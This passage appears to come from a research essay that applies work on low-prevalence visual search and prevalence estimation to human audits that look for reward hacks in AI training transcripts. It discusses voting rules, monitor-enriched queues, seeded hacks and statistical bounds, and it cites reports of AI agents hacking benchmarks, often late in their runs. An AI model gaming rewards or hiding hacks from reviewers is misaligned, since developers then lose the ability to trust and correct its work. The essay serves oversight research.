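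The researchers then drew one, three, five or seven answers at random for each image and took the majority answer. In most conditions, larger groups made fewer errors, but at 10% prevalence they missed more of the cancerous cells.

The reason is simple when everyone has the same hit rate, h, and makes independent mistakes. A majority of three catches a target if all three people flag it, which has a probability of h³, or if exactly two do, which has a probability of 3h²(1 − h). Together these give

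3h² − 2h³

The hit rate of a three-person majority vote differs from one person's hit rate, h, by h(1 − h)(2h − 1), which is negative whenever h is below one half. In that range, a reviewer is more likely to miss a hack than catch it, and adding voters makes a miss by the majority more likely. The alternative is to escalate a transcript for further checks if any of the three reviewers flags it, which catches 1 − (1 − h)³ of the hacks.

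| One reviewer's hit rate | Majority of three | Majority of seven | Any one of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 3% | 49% |
| 30% | 22% | 13% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 88% |
| 70% | 78% | 87% | 97% |

A majority vote can lower detection even when the average hit rate is above one half. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of blatant hacks and 20% of subtle ones, and the two kinds are equally common. One reviewer catches 55% of the hacks, but a majority of three catches 54%. The majority catches nearly all the blatant hacks but only about half as many subtle ones as a single reviewer.

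Escalating a transcript when any reviewer flags it produces more false alarms than requiring a majority. If each of the three reviewers wrongly flags 1% of clean transcripts, about 300 in 10,000 will be escalated, compared with about 3 under a majority rule. Checking 300 flags is far less work than the 30,000 readings that produced them, and it is worth doing if a missed hack can spread through training.

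Chen and Howe tested a double-reading protocol in which a third person settles disagreements. This gives the same result as a majority vote of three if the third reviewer starts from scratch and has the same hit rate as the first two. It should work better if the third reviewer sees which command raised suspicion and why, since they then only have to judge the hack, not find it.

### Asking for the most suspicious item

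Taylor, Hilchey and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, tested an alternative to the usual question of whether a target is present. In what they call similarity search, people pick the item in every display that looks most like the target, whether or not the target is there. People showed a strong low-prevalence effect with ordinary instructions, but three experiments with about 40 adults each detected no such effect with similarity search.

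This fits the two-threshold model. People can't answer "absent", so they don't learn to give that answer sooner after a run of empty displays. They also never have to decide whether an item is similar enough to count as a target, so they have no criterion to raise.

But picking something from every display doesn't show which displays contain a target. At an airport, it would mean a false alarm for every harmless bag. Gillies and Kosovicheva therefore added a second step in *Reducing The Low Prevalence Effect*. People clicked on the most T-like object and then said whether it was really a T. They were less likely to accept a real T when Ts were rare. Similarly, in road videos, people located hazards regardless of prevalence but were less likely to say they would need to respond to them when hazards were rare.

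So changing the question can protect the search without protecting the final judgement. That still helps an audit, which doesn't need an immediate verdict on every transcript. Reviewers could name the most suspicious command in each transcript and rate how suspicious it is. The developer could then rank the transcripts by these ratings and investigate a fixed share from the top. The cutoff would then depend on the investigation budget instead of each reviewer's sense of how rare hacks are.

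Ranking transcripts could greatly increase the share of hacks found. At a prevalence of 0.1%, an ideal observer with a d′ of 3 who treats misses and false alarms as equally bad catches only 21% of hacks. If the same observer ranked 10,000 transcripts and the developer investigated the top 100, those 100 would include about 74% of the hacks. Only about 7 of the 100 would contain hacks, so the investigators would still need to decide which ones did. Rerunning the code or recomputing the results would make those decisions depend less on anyone's expectations.

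Nobody appears to have tested this with transcripts. A person can compare a dozen letters at a glance, but a reviewer reading 500 commands might name the first slightly odd one and stop. Ratings from different reviewers may also not be comparable. If they aren't, the developer should rank each reviewer's transcripts separately.

### Enriched queues

An automated monitor can also do the ranking and send people only the transcripts it flags, which raises the share of hacks in their queue. The odds that a transcript contains a hack are multiplied by the monitor's hit rate divided by its false alarm rate. A monitor that catches 85% of hacks and flags 5% of clean transcripts multiplies the odds by 17, which raises a prevalence of 1% to about 15%.

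The reviewers' hit rate should then improve, but they can no longer find the 15% of hacks that the monitor missed. The share of all hacks found is the monitor's hit rate multiplied by the reviewers' hit rate on the enriched queue. Results from Evans and colleagues give a rough idea of the trade-off. The mammographers they tested caught 70% of cancers when cancer was rare and 88% when half the cases had it. For that improvement alone to increase the share of cancers found, a filter would have to keep more than 70/88, or about 80%, of them. A filter that raised prevalence only to 15% would probably improve the hit rate by less, and so would have to keep more.

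The stronger argument for enrichment is that it saves time. In this example, reviewers would read only about 6% of the transcripts, so they could cover about 17 times as many training outputs in the same number of hours. When a developer can't read everything, this wider coverage easily outweighs the loss of some hacks.

Reviewers never see the lost hacks, which may include every hack of a new kind that the monitor doesn't recognise. The obvious safeguard is to have people also read a random sample of the transcripts that the monitor passed. Hacks are even rarer in that sample, at about one in 630 in this example, so it may be the best place to use seeds or suspicion ratings.

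A monitor can also mislead reviewers about the transcripts it does send. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) studied computer-aided detection, in which software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. According to the 2025 summary by Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, accurate marks reduced the effect of rarity, but people relied on the marks too much and missed more cancers when they were wrong. Highlighted commands could similarly draw a reviewer's attention away from a hack elsewhere in the transcript. Reviewers could reduce this risk by recording their own suspicions before they see the highlights, though this would take up some of the time that the monitor saves.

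## What the evidence predicts for an audit of training outputs

Nobody has measured what share of rare reward hacks human reviewers miss, but we can calculate how a given miss rate would affect an audit. Suppose a reviewer reads 2,000 randomly chosen training outputs, 10 of which contain a hack (a prevalence of 0.5%), and flags 70% of the hacks and 1% of the clean outputs. These figures are illustrative. The 70% hit rate matches that of the mammographers Evans and colleagues tested in the clinic, and the 1% false alarm rate is a round number.

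| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a hack | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Clean | 20 | 1,970 | 1,990 |
| Total | 27 | 1,973 | 2,000 |

Only 7 of the 27 flags, or 26%, are real. The general formula, which *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives for medical tests, is

share of flags that are real = pH/[pH + (1 − p)F]

Most flags are false even though the reviewer rarely flags clean work, because there are 199 clean outputs for every hack. The outputs the reviewer passes still contain three hacks, about one in 660, compared with one in 200 before the review. These figures are averages, and with only 10 hacks to find, a reviewer with a true hit rate of 70% could easily catch as few as 4 or as many as 9.

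### What a clean result proves

Now suppose that an audit finds no hacks at all. Veterinary scientists face the same problem when they want to show that a country's cattle are free of a disease. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in a review of methods for showing that an infection is absent, describe the usual solution. One picks a low prevalence, assumes that the disease is present at that level, and asks how likely the survey would have been to detect it. For an audit of n outputs, the chance of finding at least one hack is

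1 − (1 − pH)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the prevalence at which this chance reaches 95%, so that a clean result would occur only 5% of the time. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, that happens when npH is about 3, and the bound is

p_max ≈ 3/(n × H)

With perfect detection, this bound becomes 3/n, which drug researchers call the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thorough the detection methods were before concluding anything from a count of zero. In an audit, the hit rate measures that thoroughness.

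| Hit rate | Upper bound after 600 clean outputs | Upper bound after 2,000 clean outputs | Outputs needed to rule out 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50% | 0.15% | 3,000 |
| 70% | 0.71% | 0.21% | 4,300 |
| 50% | 1.0% | 0.30% | 6,000 |
| 30% | 1.7% | 0.50% | 10,000 |

If reviewers miss a larger share of hacks as hacks become rarer, a developer who wants to rule out a prevalence of 0.1% needs to know the hit rate at that prevalence and can't use one measured at 5%. A reviewer who catches 70% of hacks at 5% prevalence but 50% at 0.1% would have to read 6,000 outputs, instead of the 4,300 that the 70% hit rate implies.

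The formula also requires somebody to investigate every flag, so that "no hacks found" means no confirmed hacks. Meletis and colleagues note that investigators surveying for rare diseases usually follow up each positive result until they confirm it or show that it was false. If the follow-up wrongly dismisses 10% of the real hacks that a reviewer flags, the reviewer's 70% hit rate becomes 63% for the whole audit.

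The probability that hacks are present also depends on how likely they seemed before the audit, so a 95% bound doesn't give that probability. Suppose a developer thought it equally likely that none of a training run's outputs contained hacks or that 0.5% did. After reviewers found no hacks in 600 outputs, the probability of hacks would fall from 50% to 5% if reviewers caught every hack they saw, but only to 11% if they caught 70% and 29% if they caught 30%.

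#### Hacks that cluster

Training outputs come from many environments, and a flaw in one environment's verifier can produce hacks only there. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug researchers can apply the rule of three to subgroups of patients, such as one age group. If 600 clean outputs come equally from 20 environments, each environment contributes only 30. With a 70% hit rate, the upper bound on the hack rate in any single environment is about 14%.

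Clustering weakens the overall bound too, because several outputs from one environment are partly repeats of the same evidence. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* gives a correction called the design effect:

D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

Here b is the number of outputs from each environment, and ρ measures how alike outputs from the same environment are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). Dividing the sample size by D gives the number of independent outputs that would be equally informative. For diseases that don't spread between individuals, ρ is typically between 0 and 0.05. ρ could be much higher for reward hacks, because one exploit may work on every attempt at a task and training reinforces it.

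If a developer takes 20 outputs from each of 30 environments and ρ is 0.2, D is 4.8 and the 600 outputs give about as much information as 125 independent outputs. The upper bound at a 70% hit rate rises from 0.71% to about 3.4%. Taking one output from each of 600 environments would avoid this loss, but reviewers would have to learn a new task for every transcript.

### Correcting the observed rate

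When an audit does produce flags, the share of outputs flagged is a poor estimate of the share with hacks. In the example, the reviewer flags 1.35% of outputs, nearly three times the true hack rate. Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain and extend. If q is the share of outputs flagged, then

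q = pH + (1 − p)F

and solving for p gives

p = (q − F)/(H − F)

In the example, this is (1.35% − 1%)/(70% − 1%), or 0.5%, which is correct. But the numerator is the difference between two similar numbers, so chance affects it greatly. The variance formula from Edwards and colleagues gives a 95% interval of about −0.2% to 1.2%, even if the developer knows H and F exactly. If the developer has to estimate F from 200 outputs known to be clean, the standard error almost triples.

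In Edwards and colleagues' example, 12 of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test in East Africa tested positive, or 5.3%. The correction reduced this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself. Much of the uncertainty came from the estimate of the test's false alarm rate, which relied on only 32 people without HIV.

The correction cannot be used when H equals F, because reviewers are then equally likely to flag clean outputs and hacks, and their flags contain no information about prevalence. It can also give an impossible answer. If the reviewer in the example happened to raise 12 false flags instead of 20, the estimated prevalence would be −0.07%.

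An audit can avoid most of these problems by investigating every flag and counting only the confirmed hacks. F is then effectively zero, and the estimate becomes the number of confirmed hacks divided by n × H. With 7 confirmed hacks, the estimate is still 7/(2,000 × 0.7) = 0.5%, but the 95% interval narrows to about 0.2% to 1.0%.

Neither version of the correction works if the hit rate comes from reviewers working under different conditions. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* stresses that the correction requires unbiased estimates of accuracy for the application at hand. An enriched sample is unlikely to provide them. Suppose reviewers had a hit rate of 94% and a false alarm rate of 6% on a set in which half the transcripts contained hacks. Putting those rates into the full formula with the 1.35% flag rate gives a prevalence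 of about −5%, which is obviously wrong. Applying the same hit rate to confirmed hacks alone gives 0.37%, which is too low but looks reasonable.

The same difficulty affects comparisons over time. Suppose a fix cuts the hack rate from 2% to 0.5%, and reviewers then catch 50% of hacks instead of 80% because hacks are rarer. Confirmed hacks would fall from 1.6% of outputs to 0.25%, so the fix would appear to have removed 84% of the hacks when it actually removed 75%. Edwards and colleagues recommend correcting each group separately when accuracy differs between groups.

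### What seeds would buy

Seeded items are the most practical way to estimate H in the real queue. If the developer in the example adds 50 seeded hacks and the reviewer finds 35, the estimated hit rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 81%.

A hit rate interval of 56% to 81% is precise enough for some purposes. With 7 confirmed hacks, a hit rate of 81% implies a prevalence of 0.43%, and a hit rate of 56% implies 0.62%. The uncertainty from finding only 7 hacks is much larger, with a range of 0.2% to 1.0%, so a developer who wants a better estimate of prevalence should spend extra time reviewing real outputs rather than more seeds. If the audit finds nothing in 2,000 outputs, a developer can be cautious and use the low end of the hit rate interval, which raises the upper bound on prevalence from 0.21% to 0.27%.

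Fifty seeds are too few to estimate the hit rate for each type of hack precisely, or to compare early and late review. If the seeds include ten hacks of each of five types and reviewers find 7 of the 10 for one type, the interval for that type's hit rate runs from 40% to 89%. If half the seeds appear early in a reviewer's sessions and half late, the margin of error on the difference in hit rates is about 25 percentage points. Narrowing that to 10 points would take roughly 160 seeds in each half.

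All these intervals apply only to hacks that resemble the seeds. If a third of the real hacks were of a kind nobody seeded, and the reviewer caught 20% of those, the overall hit rate would be 53%, below the whole interval estimated from the seeds.

Seeds also make hacks more common in the queue. In the example, adding 50 seeds raises the prevalence from 0.5% to 2.9%, and reaching 10% takes about 211. If reviewers have a fixed number of hours, their hit rate on real hacks must rise from 70% to about 72% with 50 seeds, or about 77% with 211, for them to find as many real hacks as they would without seeds.

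Signal detection theory suggests how much seeding should raise the hit rate. The reviewer in the example has a d′ of 2.85 and a criterion of 0.90. If the stakes stay the same, the ideal criterion falls by 0.63 when 50 seeds raise prevalence from 0.5% to 2.9%, and by 1.09 when 211 seeds raise it to 10%. In practice, people make only part of the ideal adjustment, about 15% for the mammographers and about three-quarters for Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers. Those fractions would give the reviewer a hit rate between 73% and 84% with 50 seeds, and between 75% and 91% with 211.

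Based on these numbers, the benefit of the smaller set of seeds should just about make up for the effort of reviewing it, but the benefit of the larger set might not. This is a conjecture because it assumes reviewers learn from seeds exactly as they learn from real hacks. Becker and colleagues found that seeds mainly helped people find similar targets, so they might not help reviewers find other hacks at all.

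### How far the findings from search tasks carry over

The calculations so far take the hit rate as given. Predicting how it would change requires judging how closely an audit resembles the tasks researchers have studied. Here, a prediction is well supported if several experiments agree on its direction and at least one took place in real or realistic work. It is plausible if the evidence conflicts or comes from a task that differs from an audit in an important way, and a conjecture if it rests mostly on reasoning.

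Good evidence supports the prediction that reviewers will miss a larger share of hacks when hacks are rare. The same effect has appeared in volunteers, mammographers and people sorting email, and Caruso and colleagues expect rarity to make searchers more reluctant to report a target in nearly all future search experiments. The size of the increase is a conjecture. If reviewers' criteria shifted by between 0.44 (the mammographers' shift) and 0.8 (the shift in Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers), a reviewer who catches 70% of hacks in the real queue would catch between 83% and 91% in a practice set where half the outputs contain hacks.

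#### Long transcripts

A reviewer can't see a whole transcript at once, so they could give up at many points. If they stop early, they could miss the hack, because hacks often come late. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, located the first visible sign of hacking in 51 benchmark runs by AI agents. In the median run it appeared 71% of the way through. In 30 of the 51 runs (59%) it appeared in the final third, where someone who read only the first two-thirds of the transcript would have missed it.

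It is less certain whether reviewers would stop early. People inspect fewer items in a still picture when targets are rare, but Dewis, Metcalf and colleagues (2026), in *No stone unturned*, found no such change when people had to uncover the items themselves. Participants rotated virtual cubes to look for a T among Ls on the faces. A T was present in 10% of trials for one group and 50% for the other, and nobody received feedback after practice. The group with rare targets missed more of them, even though both groups uncovered about 95% of the hidden faces before answering "absent". Rarity didn't make people turn the cubes faster either.

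In more than 90% of the misses, the T had been in view. Dewis and colleagues think that people became more cautious about accepting an item as the target, and that handling the cubes may also have left them less attention for looking. People may have searched so thoroughly because they had trouble remembering which faces they had already checked.

Scrolling through a transcript and opening files is more like turning cubes than looking at a still picture, so the cube results are serious evidence against simply predicting that reviewers will quit early. But the largest display had 48 faces and took about 40 seconds to search, while a transcript can have hundreds of commands, and Dewis and colleagues expect people to search less thoroughly in messier settings. It is plausible that reviewers will stop early on long transcripts, and that many who reach the end will have scrolled past the hack.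 A log of which files a reviewer opened would reveal only the early stopping.

#### Inference instead of recognition

Most search experiments use targets that people recognise on sight, but a reward hack may consist of ordinary commands that are wrong only because of what the task required. Huang and colleagues give the example of an agent that reports an improved mathematical bound. A reviewer can tell whether the improvement is genuine only by checking whether the bound's assumptions hold.

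People seem to be especially bad at finding rare targets that they know only by description. In an experiment in *How did I miss that?*, 12 people looked both for specific targets and for anything in certain categories. When category targets made up a fifth of all targets, people missed 37.5% of them, compared with 5% of the specific ones. When the two were equally common, people missed 23% of the category targets and 9% of the specific ones. The difference disappeared when category targets were four times as common as specific ones.

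An exploit that makes the program exit before the tests finish is like a specific target, while "anything that raises the score without doing the task" is a category. A developer can often write an automatic search for a specific exploit, which leaves human reviewers to search for the category. The hacks left for people to find are therefore plausibly the ones whose detection rates fall most when they are rare. The ideal-observer rule also supports this, since it prescribes a larger shift towards caution when d′ is low.

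#### Many types of hack

The overall hack rate can hide large differences in how common each type of hack is. Huang and colleagues sorted 923 summaries that AI models wrote of their own hacks, in experiments that permitted hacking. Three-quarters described hacks that used leaked test data, and the other recurring types made up between 3% and 7% each. The mix in a real training run would differ, because these tasks made leaked data easy to reach. If the type that made up 5% of these hacks had the same share in the worked example, it would appear in one output in 4,000, and the 2,000 outputs would have only a 39% chance of containing at least one.

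People miss a type of target more often when that type is rare, even if targets in general are not. The 27 participants in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* watched for targets defined by colour and others defined by orientation. They missed more of whichever type was less common, while their overall miss rate stayed about the same. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* and the baggage-screening game support this finding with more target types.

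The prediction that reviewers will miss a larger share of the rarer types of hack is well supported for types that look different from one another. It is only plausible for types that share a recognisable sign, such as an edit to the scoring code, because a reviewer may search for that sign and find them all. The overall hit rate wouldn't reveal that rare types were being missed more often. If 8 of the 10 hacks in the example were of a common type that the reviewer caught 80% of the time, and 2 were of rare types caught 30% of the time, the overall hit rate would still be 70%.

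Prevalence also varies between tasks. When Huang and colleagues gave models ordinary instructions that didn't mention hacking, the models hacked in 30.5% of runs on open-ended research tasks and 2.9% on narrower programming tasks. A reviewer who moved from the programming tasks to the research tasks might at first remain too reluctant to flag hacks, although nobody has tested this with transcripts.

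#### Little or no feedback

Reviewers seldom learn whether they were right to pass an output. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a paper about people who check identity documents, points out that a human screener would be unnecessary if the truth about each case were already known. Caruso and colleagues warn that experiments with feedback on every trial may therefore exaggerate how much low prevalence affects work done without feedback.

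Without feedback, the effect of low prevalence seems to depend on whether people already know that targets are rare. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked novices and medical professionals to identify cancerous blood cells without telling them how common these were. When cancerous cells were rare, both groups became more reluctant to report them if they received feedback, the professionals less so, but neither group changed much without it. In earlier work that Lyu and colleagues review, however, people who had been told the prevalence, or knew it from their jobs, became more reluctant to report targets even without feedback. A reviewer who is told at the outset that one output in 200 contains a hack may therefore miss more hacks than one who is told nothing.

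Feedback can affect reviewers' judgments even after it stops. Novices who first did the blood-cell task with feedback stayed reluctant to call cells cancerous once the feedback ended, even though half the cells they then saw were cancerous. Their criterion showed no sign of recovering over 120 images. A reviewer trained with feedback on a queue where hacks are rare could also be slow to react when a new hack starts to spread, though this is conjecture.

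When reward hacks are rare and reviewers get no feedback, reviewers might even flag more outputs. In the experiment on prevalence-induced concept change that most resembles an audit, people acting as an ethics board read research proposals and began to reject innocuous ones when unethical ones became rarer (Harvard, 2018). *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) found that this widening of a concept persisted even when people knew about it in advance and when they were paid to resist it.

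Lyu and colleagues note that the effect is weaker and less consistent in tasks where the right answer is clearer, and Wolfe saw only a hint of it with skin lesions. The standard for a reward hack is clear in some cases, such as deleting a test, and vague in others, such as writing code that handles only the tested inputs. If reviewers get no feedback and have only a loose definition to work from, they will plausibly flag more borderline outputs as hacks become rarer. Whether their total number of flags will also rise is conjecture, since knowing that hacks are rare makes reviewers less likely to flag an output.

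The direction greatly affects an audit's results. The table shows three reviewers of the same 2,000 outputs who are equally good at telling hacks from clean work (d′ = 2.85) but differ in how readily they flag an output.

| Reviewer | False alarm rate | Hacks found, of 10 | False flags | Share of outputs flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More cautious | 0.2% | 4.9 | 4 | 0.4% | 55% |
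| As in the example | 1% | 7.0 | 20 | 1.35% | 26% |
| Readier to flag | 3% | 8.3 | 60 | 3.4% | 12% |

A developer who used the share of flagged outputs to estimate the hack rate would get estimates that differed by a factor of almost eight across reviewers. The cautious reviewer's estimate would be closest to the true rate, but only because that reviewer's false flags nearly equal the missed hacks in number.

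#### Reviewers who set their own pace

At ten minutes per transcript, one person would need about 330 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work, to review 2,000 transcripts. That work would be spread over many sessions, so any decline in performance with time on task may repeat in every session rather than continue steadily from the first transcript to the last.

If reviewers can choose their own pace and breaks, the decline will plausibly be small. The English mammography records suggest that the number of cancers found falls by about 8% over the course of 200 cases, but they are also compatible with no fall. A similar decline within each session would lower the hit rate in the example from 70% to about 64%, for an average of 67%. Over the whole audit, this would reduce the expected number of hacks found by about a third of one hack.

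A strict quota could make the decline larger by making reviewers work faster. Among airport screeners who worked quickly, the hit rate fell from 94% to 87% within 30 minutes. An equal shift on the bell-curve scale would lower a reviewer's hit rate from 70% to about 54%. There is good evidence that a fast pace worsens the decline in watching and screening tasks, but this is only plausible for reading, since nobody has tested reviewers at different speeds.

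Reviewers who set their own pace can still lose attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence and concluded that mind wandering was the main reason they missed rare ones. If the same is true of transcripts, a reviewer with no deadline could still read a hack without taking it in, and the extra time would help only if they noticed the lapse and went back.
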